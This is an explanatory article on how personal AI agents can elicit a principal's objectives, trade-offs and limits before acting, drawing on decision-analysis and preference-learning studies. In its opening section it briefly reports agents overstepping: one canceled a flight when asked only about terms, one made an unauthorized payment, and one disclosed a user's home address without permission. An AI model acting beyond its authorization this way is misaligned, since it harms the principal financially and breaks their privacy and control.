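# How to interview a person before an AI agent acts for them

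## What a personal agent has to learn, and why asking is difficult

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, its principal, in tasks such as buying, booking, writing or negotiating. Unlike a chatbot that only recommends a hotel, a personal agent with access to a credit card can book the room. To do this well, it needs to know what the principal wants, and most principals have told it very little. In an elicitation interview, the agent asks questions to find out before it acts. Much of what is known about how to conduct these interviews, and how they go wrong, comes from decision analysts, market researchers and psychologists, who questioned people about their wants for decades before AI agents existed.

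### What agents do now, and what a wrong guess costs

Personal agents became a mass product in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in September and says that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada created a Muse agent within a month and a half (NPR, *AI agents can save you money*, 2026). Meta says shopping is the most common use. One retired user in Houston let Muse read his email, and it led him to a $54.11 refund he had not thought to ask for. He also had it phone companies to cancel one subscription and negotiate a lower price for another, which saves him about $500 a year. OpenAI (with Dots), Anthropic (with Duet) and the startup Instinct offer competing assistants. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) identifies their readiness to act unprompted as the main change from older assistants such as Siri and Alexa. This readiness also makes knowing the principal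 more important, because an agent that starts a task by itself has no instruction to interpret.

Some early mistakes were expensive. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) retells users' posts about Instinct. One user asked for a flight's cancellation terms, and the bot canceled the flight. Another paid $200 over a restaurant reservation he had never authorized. These anecdotes come from a small outlet and don't show how often such mistakes happen, but they do show that a misread request can do damage before the principal hears of it.

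The principal may well have to pay for the error. Banks treat an agent's purchase as authorized by the customer, according to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, and Wells Fargo's terms now make customers who give an agent their login solely responsible for what it does. On November 11, 2026, United Airlines banned AI agents from making reservations for travelers and named unintended purchases among the risks, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026).

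An obvious remedy is to make the principal approve everything. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet works this way, according to Bot Mutiny's *United Bans AI Agents; OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The wallet shows the user what the agent wants to buy, how much it will cost and which card will pay, and nothing goes through until the user confirms with a fingerprint or a face scan. That will stop a visibly wrong purchase, but it does much less about a better option that the agent discarded ten steps earlier, because the principal sees only the one it kept. An agent can also do harm without buying anything. One Muse user told NPR that his agent had given his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without permission.

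### "Find me something cheap"

Suppose a principal needs a flight and gives the agent the instruction "find me something cheap". The agent must book one of two:

| | Flight A | Flight B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $450 | $700 |
| Journey time | 18 hours | 10 hours |
| Refundable | No | Yes |

Flight A matches the literal request. But people use "cheap" loosely, and the principal may have meant "don't waste my money". If the trip falls through, the $450 spent on A could be wasted. If the longer journey costs the principal a day's pay, A may be the more expensive flight. But a student with a free week could justifiably be annoyed if the agent booked B.

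*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the technical work, defines personalization as allowing the same task to end differently for different users. It writes the agent's rule for choosing an action as π(a | s, h, p), where *a* is the action, *s* is the state of the world (such as the fares on offer), *h* is what the agent has in memory and has worked out so far, and *p* is its representation of the user's preferences. The student and the worker can send the same instruction on the same day and see the same fares. Their bookings should differ because of what the agent knows about each of them, and the interview should supply that knowledge.

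### Five things to learn

That knowledge is of several kinds, and a question that works for one kind can fail for another.

The easiest things for an agent to learn are facts about the principal, such as whether the meeting date is fixed, whether an employer is paying for the ticket, or whether the principal has a bad back. These facts are settled before anyone asks about them, and the agent can look some of them up in a calendar or an inbox, with some loss of privacy for the principal. When the agent is missing one, it is usually because the principal didn't think to mention it.

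Objectives are what the principal wants the decision to achieve. The instruction includes one, a low price. A short journey and the freedom to cancel are probably objectives too, and arriving fit to work may be another. An objective missing from the agent's list doesn't affect its choice, so an agent that doesn't know about the bad back would add six hours in a narrow seat to save a dollar.

Even with a complete list of objectives, the agent can't choose between A and B until it knows the principal's trade-off, meaning how much of one objective they would give up for more of another. If we set the refund aside, flight B costs $250 more and saves eight hours, or $31.25 per hour saved. A principal who would pay more than that for each hour should fly B, and one who would pay less should fly A. Few people have such a figure ready when asked.

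A limit is something the agent must not do, or must not do without asking, whatever the benefit. "Never give out my address" is a limit, so the agent must not give out the address even to get a discount. Limits and trade-offs sound alike in ordinary speech. A principal who says "keep it under $600" may have no more money in the account, or may be happy to pay $610 for a much better flight. An agent that guesses wrong will either overspend or reject good options without telling the principal.

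Finally, the agent has to learn how the principal wants to be consulted. Say the fare for Flight A expires at midnight and the principal is asleep. Should the agent book, let the fare go, or call the principal? People differ even on smaller matters, which makes any single default hard to justify. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent reaches the checkout on a $300 purchase.

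### Watching instead of asking

Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they want, from revealed preferences, what their choices show, and they have mostly trusted the second. *The New Science of Pleasure* (McFadden, 2013) describes the traditional view, which goes back to Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham, that choices in the marketplace provide all the measurements anyone needs. This view is attractive because buyers spend money on their choices, while answering a survey costs nothing. By this reasoning, an agent that can read years of a person's receipts might seem to have no need to interview them.

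Direct questions also have a mixed record. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic discuss contingent valuation, a survey method in which researchers ask people to put a money value on things such as protecting a wetland. Critics had complained that the answers reflect intentions rather than behavior, that the questionnaires leave out important information, and that context affects the results.

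Receipts also leave out information the agent needs. Ten long, cheap flights in a row might reflect the principal's taste, a year when money was short, or an employer's travel policy, and the bookings look the same in all three cases. Past choices also don't show what the principal would want in a new situation, such as a first trip with a baby. They are least useful for learning limits, because if a principal has never done something, the agent can't tell whether it is forbidden or has never come up.

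Xu and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI agents between explicit preferences, which users state directly, and implicit ones, which the agent infers from behavior and context. They find that explicit signals are often highly informative but sparse, so developers frequently rely on implicit ones. An interview is a way to collect more explicit preferences.

### Whether there is an answer to find

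All of this assumes that the principal has preferences for the agent to discover. Researchers have long disagreed about that.

On one view, people's preferences are more or less stored in their minds, and they can report them when asked. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) attributes this assumption to economics and to conjoint analysis, a market research method that uses a buyer's judgments of whole products to work out how much each feature matters to them. If this view is right, an interviewer is measuring something that already exists. Two equivalent questions should get the same answer, apart from random error, which the interviewer can reduce by asking again and averaging the answers. The best interview is then the shortest one that is precise enough.

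On the other view, people build at least some preferences while they answer. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, cites experiments in which logically equivalent ways of asking produced systematically different answers, even reversing which option people ranked first. This is a problem for the first view because averaging removes random slips but not a shift that the question itself produces. Slovic also asks in what sense preferences exist if each method gives its own ranking. One explanation, from Bettman (1998), is that people can process only so much information, so they often have no well-defined preference beforehand and build one using whatever strategy suits the task.

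Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare the interviewer to an architect, who builds a set of values, rather than an archaeologist, who uncovers existing ones. (Simon et al. (2008) also credit Gregory and his coauthors with the comparison.) The interviewer therefore has to show the principal the relevant facts and trade-offs, since an answer built without them will be a poor one, and Payne and colleagues propose a "building code" of guidelines for doing this. On this view, contradictory answers are signs that the principal hasn't settled the matter yet, not errors. The interviewer also can't avoid influencing the answers, because every question has to have some wording and some place in the order.

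If people had no preferences before they were asked, as the extreme form of the second view holds, it is hard to see what an interview could get wrong. Hoeffler and Ariely report that most researchers take a middle position, and they point out that people who started from scratch at every decision would waste what experience had taught them. In their account, which cites a 1991 article by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, the constructed view roughly fits people who are new to a domain, and the stored view roughly fits people who know it well. In their example, a first-time parent choosing a stroller notices that some models are heavy and can't decide whether that is good (stable) or bad (hard to steer). A parent who has owned a heavy one knows that she wants a light one and that weight matters to her more than anything else.

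Hoeffler and Ariely's first experiment examined how people develop stable preferences. They used unpleasant noises because nobody had experience choosing between them. Each noise had a loudness, a duration and a number of points, which counted toward the pay of the 84 students who took part. In a first round of 20 trials, one group only read descriptions of the noises, and another read them and listened. Two other groups chose between pairs of noises and then heard the one they chose. One of these groups had easy choices, in which one noise was worth fewer points and the two were otherwise identical. The other faced real trade-offs, such as more points for a louder noise. Everyone then chose between ten new noises in all 45 possible pairs. Preferences developed and stabilized fastest among the students who had faced real trade-offs. In two later studies, making a choice and making choices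 repeatedly also increased stability.

Findings about irritating noise may not apply to air travel, and a stable preference isn't necessarily a good one, since a person can settle firmly on whatever the first few choices suggested. Still, the result is useful to an interviewer because hard choices between realistic options seem to help people work out what they want. It is also a little uncomfortable, because a principal may leave the interview with preferences that they didn't have when it began.

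The same person can also have settled preferences about some things and not others. Someone who flies every week may know to the dollar what a shorter journey is worth to them, but have no idea what to pay for a refundable ticket because they have never canceled a trip. The interviewer therefore can't rely on a label such as "experienced traveler" and has to judge, for each answer, whether the principal is reporting a preference or making one up on the spot.

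### Where the methods come from

Decision analysis, the discipline of helping people make hard choices, provides the structure. The analyst breaks a decision into objectives, scores each option on each objective, and asks the decision maker how much the objectives matter relative to one another. In the simplest version, the value of a flight is a weighted sum, V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃, where the *v*'s are scores for its price, journey time and refund terms, and the *w*'s are the weights. Most of the difficulty is in eliciting the weights. Analysts have tried this with laypeople on questions much less familiar than airfares. In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel combined focus groups with direct questions about values in two forums, where members of the West German public worked through what mattered to them in long-term energy policy. People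 are unlikely to give a plane ticket that much attention, so a personal agent has to use a much less demanding version.

Most of the warnings come from the psychology of judgment. Experiments in that field have found order effects, in which an earlier question changes a later answer, and framing effects, in which two descriptions of the same facts get different answers. "You lose $450 if you cancel" and "you save $250 by giving up the refund" are both true of Flight A, but a principal may well react differently to them. Psychologists have also tested what makes answers steadier, as Hoeffler and Ariely did in their experiments with noises.

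Active preference learning, a machine learning approach, aims to learn what a person wants by asking few questions. The agent keeps a set of possible descriptions of the principal, each with a probability, and calculates how much an answer would help before it asks the question. One measure is information gain, the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about the principal. Another is the value of a question, the expected improvement in the decision before subtracting the burden of asking. The two measures can rank questions differently. "Window or aisle?" may teach the agent something about the principal without changing the choice between A and B, while asking how much an hour is worth to them could reverse it. Xu and colleagues describe CURIO, a recent system whose training rewards it for working out what type of user it is talking to over the course of a conversation.

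These calculations usually assume, as the stored view does, that the principal has a fixed preference and reports it with some random error. That is a fair approximation for the weekly flyer's feeling about journey times, but it is risky for the refund, because the question the agent picked as the most informative may create the preference that the agent then records.

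## Written instructions, conversation or sample choices

The designer of an elicitation interview has to decide what kind of evidence to collect before writing any questions. A principal who needs a flight could write the agent a paragraph about how they like to travel, answer the agent's questions, or pick one flight from each of several pairs and let the agent infer the reasons for their choices.

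Each form takes the principal some time or effort. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, write the designer's problem as minimizing α·C(s) + β·A(f, f̂(s)), where *s* is what the principal supplied, *C* is the time or effort it took them, and *A* is the distance between the principal's own decisions, *f*, and the agent's predictions of them, f̂(s). The weights α and β represent how much the designer cares about saving the principal effort and getting the decisions right. Picking one of two flights takes a few seconds, but the principal could have many reasons for the choice. A full page on their travel habits could tell the agent a great deal, if the principal had the patience to write it and knew what to include.

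### Some people write much better instructions than others

A written instruction needs only a text box, but it leaves nearly all the work to the principal. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, measured how much people differ in how well they do that work. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used Toyota Camry, once as buyer and once as seller. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal gave them $4,000 to divide. The researchers paid people according to how much their agents won and let them run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

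Everyone therefore had the same goal, so differences in taste shouldn't have mattered. The results still varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. Differences in the text of the instructions explained about 63% of the variation, and measured personal characteristics about 17%. Switching to better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk by Imas, adds that the gender gap in the agents' results ran in the opposite direction from the gap between human negotiators. So a designer can't assume that people who bargain well in person will also instruct an agent well.

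Haggling takes strategy as well as a clear goal, so some of these people may have known what they wanted but chosen a bad way to get it. That happened in an online negotiation contest in February 2025, which MIT Sloan describes. Cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, though many participants had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best. A principal who writes "be tough with the seller" has given the agent a tactic, but the agent may still not know whether the principal would rather pay $300 more or lose the car.

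### Thirteen choices against a paragraph

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) directly compared written instructions with sample choices. Their analysis covers 267 adults in the United States, who first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each lottery was a gamble with stated prizes and probabilities. Each person then wrote an instruction for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could look back at their 13 choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents. Each person's bonus depended on one decision picked at random, which could be an agent's, so people had a reason to instruct the agent well.

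For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, one given the first 13 choices and the other given the written instruction. They calculated each agent's match rate, the share of new choices in which the agent picked what the person picked. They also tried agents with other information.

| What the agent had | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
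| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instruction | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |

The three-point gap between choices and instructions is statistically reliable but small. An agent with no information reached 65%. The instruction added six points to that and the choices added nine, so the gap looks larger as a share of the improvement. Neither form came close to a full account of the person. Both agents did very well on easy pairs, where one lottery was plainly better (99% with choices, 95% with instructions), and much worse on hard ones (69% and 66%). A standard economic model of risk-taking, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75%, so Claude probably learned about as much from the choices as a conventional method would.

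Two sample choices were enough to match the written instruction if they came from the harder pairs. Two choices from easy pairs did worse, presumably because nearly everyone answers an easy pair the same way. The method of choosing questions by calculation, covered later, builds on this difference.

Agents that read Claude's written descriptions did about as well as agents that had the choices, so people's instructions didn't do worse simply because they were in words. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's instructions averaged 239. People's instructions used words such as "highest" and "chance" far more often, and Claude's used "expected" and "value". The writer's skill also matters when the writer is a model. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its match rate was 71% with its own descriptions and 74% with Claude's.

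Some people's preferences are harder to describe than others'. Suppose someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. If we cut both probabilities to a quarter, the choice becomes a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and the same person may now choose the chance of $45. Expected utility theory, the standard model of choice under risk, rules this out. Preferring the sure $30 means that u(30) > 0.8·u(45), where *u* is the value the person places on a sum and u(0) = 0. Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25·u(30) > 0.2·u(45), so the person should still prefer the chance of $30.

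Ellis and Huang included four chances for this kind of reversal in the first 13 pairs, and three quarters of people reversed at least once. For each additional reversal, the match rate was 4.1 points lower for the agent given the written instruction and 2.6 points lower for the agent given the sample choices. People who never reversed did about equally well with either form. A rule such as "take the better average" fits them tolerably well, but someone who reverses would have to explain how they feel about certainty, which few people can do in a text box.

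People were also poor at judging which form gave them the more accurate agent. The choices did so for 46% of people and the instruction for 28%, with ties for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked each person which agent should decide for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.133). Most people picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, but their expectations were often wrong. A designer therefore shouldn't decide which form to use by asking principals whether they would rather write an instruction or make sample choices.

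### What lotteries cannot show

The experiment used lotteries, which can be described more completely than most options. Everything relevant was on the screen, including the average payment and how much it varied, so nobody's choice depended on a bad back or an employer's travel policy. The experiment therefore can't show how well choices reveal objectives that nobody has listed. It also included no firm limits, since there was no lottery that people would refuse at any price. The new pairs were close variations on the old ones, and people saw them in the same half-hour session, whereas an agent that applies preferences about weekend trips to a family funeral has to generalize much further.

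The design probably favored the written instructions, because people wrote them just after making 13 choices, with those choices in view. A principal who writes to an agent without first making such choices has not had that practice.

A deeper problem is that choices can contain mistakes. The match rate counts an agent as right when it picks what the person picked, even if the person misread the screen. If a principal overlooks a "+1 day" next to the arrival time and picks that flight, an agent that learns from the choice may conclude that they don't mind arriving a day late. The reversals above are harder to classify. Shown both choices side by side, one person might want to change one of them and another might stand by both, so the agent has to ask. Ellis and Huang name present bias, the pull of immediate rewards, as a case where people's choices and statements may differ and it may be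 unclear which reflects their true preference. For example, someone who keeps booking the cheapest fare and regretting it at the airport might not want an agent that learns to do the same.

### Questions from a language model

An interview can bring out the reasons behind a choice, and things that none of the options on the screen raise. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed people before agents traded their belongings for them. The idea of letting a language model conduct the interview goes back to Li and colleagues, who called their method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. In the final version of their paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) report experiments with 388 people, who each spent up to five minutes on a single method. Some wrote a description of their preferences and others answered questions from GPT-4. On one topic, two further groups labeled real examples.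 Everyone then made decisions on a set of test cases, and GPT-4 predicted those decisions from their descriptions, answers or labels.

Li and colleagues tried three types of question. GPT-4 either made up a concrete case for the person to judge, asked a yes-or-no question, or asked an open-ended one, such as what the person's hobbies were and why they enjoyed them. They had first tried a free conversation, but the model repeated itself or lost track of the task, so they limited each interview to one type of question.

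The results differed by topic:

- **Online articles.** People said which of 16 articles they would read. Open-ended questions worked significantly better than written descriptions, and better than having people label real articles.
- **Moral judgments.** People judged 28 situations in which someone might steal a loaf of bread. Open-ended questions did about as well as written descriptions.
- **Email addresses.** People judged whether 54 strings looked like valid addresses. Open-ended questions again came out significantly ahead, and written descriptions did slightly worse than no information at all.

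The last result may be partly noise, but some people didn't follow the rules they had described. Li and colleagues mention a user who wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". People also overrated how well their descriptions covered their preferences. On a seven-point scale, their average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles once they saw the test cases, and from 5.4 to 4.8 for the bread question.

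People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing instructions, and often less so. Judging examples and answering yes-or-no questions were the easiest. Open-ended questions took more effort but led to better predictions.

These experiments were small, with about 20 to 30 people for each method and topic. The main score averages the improvement in GPT-4's predictions over the five minutes, so methods that improve predictions sooner score higher. After five minutes, the interviews were generally still ahead, but not always significantly. Most of their improvement came early and then leveled off. When the researchers reran the predictions with GPT-4o, open-ended questions kept their lead for articles but fell behind for email addresses. GPT-4o was more easily misled by single answers. One user answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain a period after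 the @ sign, and GPT-4o inferred that this user would reject "user@domain.edu", but the user accepted it.

An interviewer can also get stuck on one topic. In one interview, after a user expressed a liking for post-apocalyptic fiction, the open-source model Mixtral kept asking about it for more than ten turns, until the user asked to talk about running instead. Mixtral then asked whether running could help people prepare for emergencies. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4 or Mixtral, but a designer should still check that the interviewer changes topics.

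If people construct preferences while they answer, an interview by a language model might also change what they want. Li and colleagues compared people who had talked to the model with people who had only written a description, and about the same share of each group said "yes" to each test case. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison would miss opposite shifts that cancelled out. Both groups had also just spent several minutes thinking about the topic, which could itself have changed their preferences.

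GATE seems to contradict Ellis and Huang, since words worked better than examples for articles in GATE, but worse than choices for lotteries in Ellis and Huang's study. The most likely explanation is that lotteries differ only in their prizes and probabilities, so each choice is evidence of the person's attitude to risk. Articles differ in topic, tone, length and source, among other things, so rejecting one doesn't show why the person disliked it. Ellis and Huang's participants also described their preferences without questions to prompt them, unlike GATE's. Flights are somewhere in between. Price and journey time are numbers, so a few choices could show how the principal weighs them, but no pair of flights will reveal that the principal wants to avoid the airport where they once lost a suitcase.

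### Turning choices into text the principal can edit

After a conversation or a set of sample choices, the agent also needs to write a preference record, which is a summary of the interview that it will act on, so that the principal can read and correct it.

This step matters more for choices. Suppose the principal picks Flight B, which is shorter and refundable, over the cheaper Flight A. A common model gives the probability of that choice as 1/(1 + e^−(V_B − V_A)), where *V* is the weighted sum of a flight's scores. The agent looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. But a large weight on journey time and a large weight on refunds explain this choice equally well, and the two would lead to different bookings next time.

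In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people settle such questions themselves. A language model first writes reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses those reasons into a short list of named dimensions. For movies, the ten dimensions included emotional depth, humor and suspense. After a person chooses, the system shows what it would infer about the three dimensions on which the options differ most. The person can keep or delete each inference, or move it along a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The system then fits its weights to the choices, with a penalty for straying far from the edited statements.

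The researchers tested this with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on movies, with 20 choices each. The named dimensions predicted choices better than the same number of random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies. For dilemmas, letting people keep or delete inferences added another 4.5 points, and letting them use the scale added 2.3. The edits helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, as in a short interview.

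For movies, the scale added 2.6 points, but keeping or deleting inferences added nothing. People still clearly preferred the summaries that came from this editing. A principal's approval of the record therefore doesn't show that the agent will choose better, and the agent still needs to be tested on new choices.

### Turning answers into rules

After an interview, the agent could keep the transcript and reread it before each decision, as GATE does. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) instead have the model turn the answers into a short numbered list of rules. Their system, CLIPR, starts from sample requests, looks for features on which the possible responses differ, and asks about those the conversation hasn't settled. It then writes the rules using both the answers and the sample requests.

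On three sets of household tasks with simulated users, CLIPR chose the preferred action more often than GATE did. On kitchen tasks, CLIPR was right 83% of the time and GATE 64%. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR scored 84% and GATE 70% on kitchen requests like those in the interview, but they were nearly level on less familiar requests (87% and 85%). Some of CLIPR's lead may come from the feedback it received on earlier decisions, which GATE did not get. Even so, a list of rules is short enough to read, and rules that one model wrote often worked for another, so a principal who changes agents might not have to start again.

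Rewriting an answer as a rule can also distort it. In an excerpt from the study, a participant said to avoid caffeine after 2 p.m., but CLIPR's rule was to avoid it after lunch. For someone who eats at noon, that rule starts two hours too early. The same person said they liked sweet things and would take fruit over chips, but the resulting rule mentioned only healthy food. Both errors are easy to spot if the agent shows each rule next to the words it came from.

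Later corrections need care too, since one confused answer could spoil a good rule. CLIPR asks for clarification when its accuracy drops unexpectedly, and adopts a revised rule only if it does at least as well as the current rule on the decisions already handled under that rule. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, this check rejected most of the proposed changes. But CLIPR assumes that preferences stay the same. If a principal has changed their mind, their old decisions will count against the new rule, so the principal should be able to overrule the check.

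### Matching the form to the matter

None of these experiments compared all three forms on everything an agent needs to learn. Together they support a rule of thumb, though it rests partly on judgment.

| What the agent needs to learn | Form to use |
|---|---|
| Facts | A direct question, if the agent can't look them up |
| Objectives | Open-ended questions in conversation |
| Trade-offs | A few hard choices between realistic options |
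| Limits | An explicit statement, in words the principal has approved |
| How to consult the principal | A conversation about specific situations |

Conversation is the better way to learn the principal's objectives, because a choice can't reveal an objective that all the options meet equally well. Once the objectives are known, sample choices are a better way to learn the trade-offs between them, since most people can pick a flight more easily than they can put a price on an hour of their time. Hard choices can also help preferences settle, as they did in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment with noises. The principal has to state limits in words, because past choices reveal them poorly and the agent shouldn't discover them by trial and error.

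The designer also has to decide what the agent does when the principal's instructions and choices disagree, because otherwise the result depends on the model. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, when an agent had both and they pointed to different lotteries, it followed the instruction 67% of the time on Claude and 49% on GPT-5.4. An explicit limit should override any pattern in past choices. With a trade-off, the agent does better to show the principal the conflict: "You said price matters most, but you paid $250 more for a shorter, refundable flight. Which should I go by?"

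## What short interviews leave out, and how to draw it out

A conversation reveals an objective only if the principal thinks of it or the agent asks about it. A principal who says "cheap, not too early, and a window seat if there is one" will probably feel they have answered the question. Experiments suggest that people often name only about half of the objectives they would agree matter to them.

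### About half the list

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, measured how much people leave out. In their first study, 62 business students imagined they were choosing an MBA program, a choice they had all made recently. Each student wrote down every objective that seemed relevant. They then read a master list of 28 objectives, such as location and the availability of electives, and ticked the ones that mattered to them. Finally, the students matched the objectives they had written to the ones they had ticked, so the researchers didn't have to guess what anyone had meant.

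On average, the students had come up with 6.0 of the objectives they ticked, and they recognized another 7.6 only when they saw them. When the students ranked their ten most important objectives, 71% had not come up with at least one of their top five, and 10% had not come up with the most important one.

The students ranked their objectives right after the matching, so pride may have led them to favor the ones they had thought of themselves. In a second study, with executive MBA students, Bond and colleagues waited about a week before asking for the ranking. The omissions then looked worse, with 79% of the students missing one of their top five objectives and 35% missing the most important one.

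Extra time to think doesn't seem to solve the problem. The third study gave 28 students who were choosing a summer internship a week to list their objectives, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people. On average, they came up with 6.8 relevant objectives and recognized 7.9 more.

A skilled interviewer doesn't get everything either. In the 1990s, Keeney interviewed 12 executives of Seagate Software, which the disk-drive maker Seagate was assembling from firms it had bought. He spoke with each for about an hour, prompted them about groups they might have overlooked, such as customers and shareholders, and sent them a written list to correct. The executives named 39 specific objectives in total, but an average of only 14 each. They later agreed as a group that the full list described what the company wanted. They didn't each confirm every objective, though, so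 some may not have cared about all 39.

### Is a tick too cheap?

Ticking a box takes no effort, so a student who ticks "allows me to meet interesting people" may just want to look thorough. If so, the master list makes the student seem to have left out something they don't actually care about.

Bond and colleagues tested this in the internship study. About five days after the students ticked objectives on the master list, they rated their relevant objectives from 1 (not important) to 9 (extremely important). The objectives they had thought of themselves averaged 7.4, and those they had only recognized averaged 6.8. The students didn't rate everything highly. The researchers had added a bogus objective that no student had mentioned, the chance to mentor other employees, and it averaged 2.9. Better communication skills, a real item from the master list that only five students had ticked, averaged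 4.7.

This answers much of the objection but not all of it. The bogus objective appeared only among the items to rate, so it tested how carefully students rated items but not how carefully they ticked them on the master list. The ratings also required no trade-offs, since nobody had to accept lower pay to meet interesting people. And Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions.

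Whether an omission does harm depends on the options. Suppose the agent knows only that the principal cares about price (weight 0.6) and journey time (weight 0.4). On each objective, it gives the better flight a score of 1 and the worse flight 0. Flight A is cheaper and Flight B is faster, so A gets 0.6, B gets 0.4, and the agent books A. Now suppose the principal also cares about being able to cancel, which only B allows, but forgot to say so. If that objective has a weight of 0.1, B rises to 0.5 and A is still the right booking. If the weight is 0.3, B rises to 0.7 and the agent has booked the wrong flight. The agent can't tell which case it is in until it asks.

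### Asking again

Laziness doesn't explain the omissions well. If it did, students who wrote short lists should have recognized more objectives afterward, and in the first study they didn't. For their next paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) had students list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them how many they had missed, and asked why they thought they had missed them. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, 49% described thinking too narrowly and 36% described not thinking hard enough. People aren't always good judges of their own thinking, but these explanations suggest pointing people toward other topics and pushing them to continue.

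The first experiment combined category headings with a second try. Twenty doctoral students who were choosing a dissertation topic listed 7.25 objectives on average. They then turned to a page with headings, such as personal objectives while a student and professional objectives after graduating, and added another 4.5. When they went through a master list, 2.9 of the objectives they ticked matched only something from the second page, which increased the number they had produced by about 30%. They rated the additions almost as highly as the originals (7.3 against 7.7). Because every student got both the headings and the second try, either could have caused the improvement.

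In the second experiment, 158 MBA students had one try at listing their objectives for choosing a program. Some got blank lines, some got category headings, and some got four sample objectives "to get you started". Students given headings listed more objectives than those given blank lines (12.7 against 9.2 on average), but both groups missed an average of 7.9 of the objectives they later ticked. The headings had apparently led people to write in more detail about things they would have mentioned anyway.

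The sample objectives did harm, because students who saw them missed 10.8 relevant objectives, nearly three more than either of the other groups. After Bond and colleagues adjusted for the head start the samples gave, these students listed about 10.5 objectives, not reliably more than students with blank lines. The likely cause of the extra omissions is part-list cueing, a memory effect in which seeing some items from a list makes the others harder to recall. Three of the four samples were about reputation or ranking, which may have kept students on that subject, and a more varied set might have done less harm. Still, an agent that asks "What matters to you, for example price, journey time or seat?" may make it harder for the principal to remember something the question doesn't list, such as a bad back.

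In the third and largest experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship, and then each got one of six follow-up requests. The simplest was to review the list and add anything they had missed. The other five began with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at first, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more without much extra effort.

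| Follow-up request | Objectives added, on average | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Ending an interview with "Anything else?" is roughly the first of these requests, and four out of five students who got that request added nothing. The warning increased the additions fivefold. Asking for a specific number increased them further, although students asked for six or nine usually gave fewer. Headings made little further difference once people had read the warning.

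Some students may have padded their lists because they had just read that more was possible, and the counts include everything they wrote, including any near-duplicates. But they rated the additions about as highly as their original objectives (7.23 versus 7.28). Every request for a number also included the warning, so the experiment can't show whether asking for a number would work without it.

Bond and colleagues recommend aiming for a list about twice as long as the first. If a principal names three priorities for a flight, the agent could reply, "Most people leave out about half of what matters to them on the first try. Can you think of three more?"

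Experienced principals need the same prompting. About half of the 295 students had already chosen their internship, and they listed no more objectives than those who were still deciding. Hoeffler and Ariely found that experience helps preferences settle, but a person can still fail to think of a settled preference when asked.

### Who writes the master list?

The evidence for category headings weakened when other researchers tried them outside a business school. Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019), in *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, worked with 71 people involved in five decisions about wastewater systems in Switzerland. Without help, participants named 3.3 objectives on average. The researchers tried category headings, an exercise in taking someone else's perspective, and a master list, but only the master list made a substantial difference, raising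 the average to 12.

Part of that increase is unsurprising, since ticking an objective is easier than thinking of one. But an agent needs to know what matters to the principal, whether they recalled it or recognized it. Seeing some items on a list can make it harder to recall the others, an effect called part-list cueing. The principal should therefore first list as much as they can alone, then respond to the warning, and see the master list only at the end.

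For common tasks, a company could build the list from the answers of earlier users, and it might not need many of them. In the Swiss study, five to nine participants were enough to name every objective that anyone raised for a given decision. Wastewater planners on one project probably have more in common than travelers do, so a list for flights would need more contributors.

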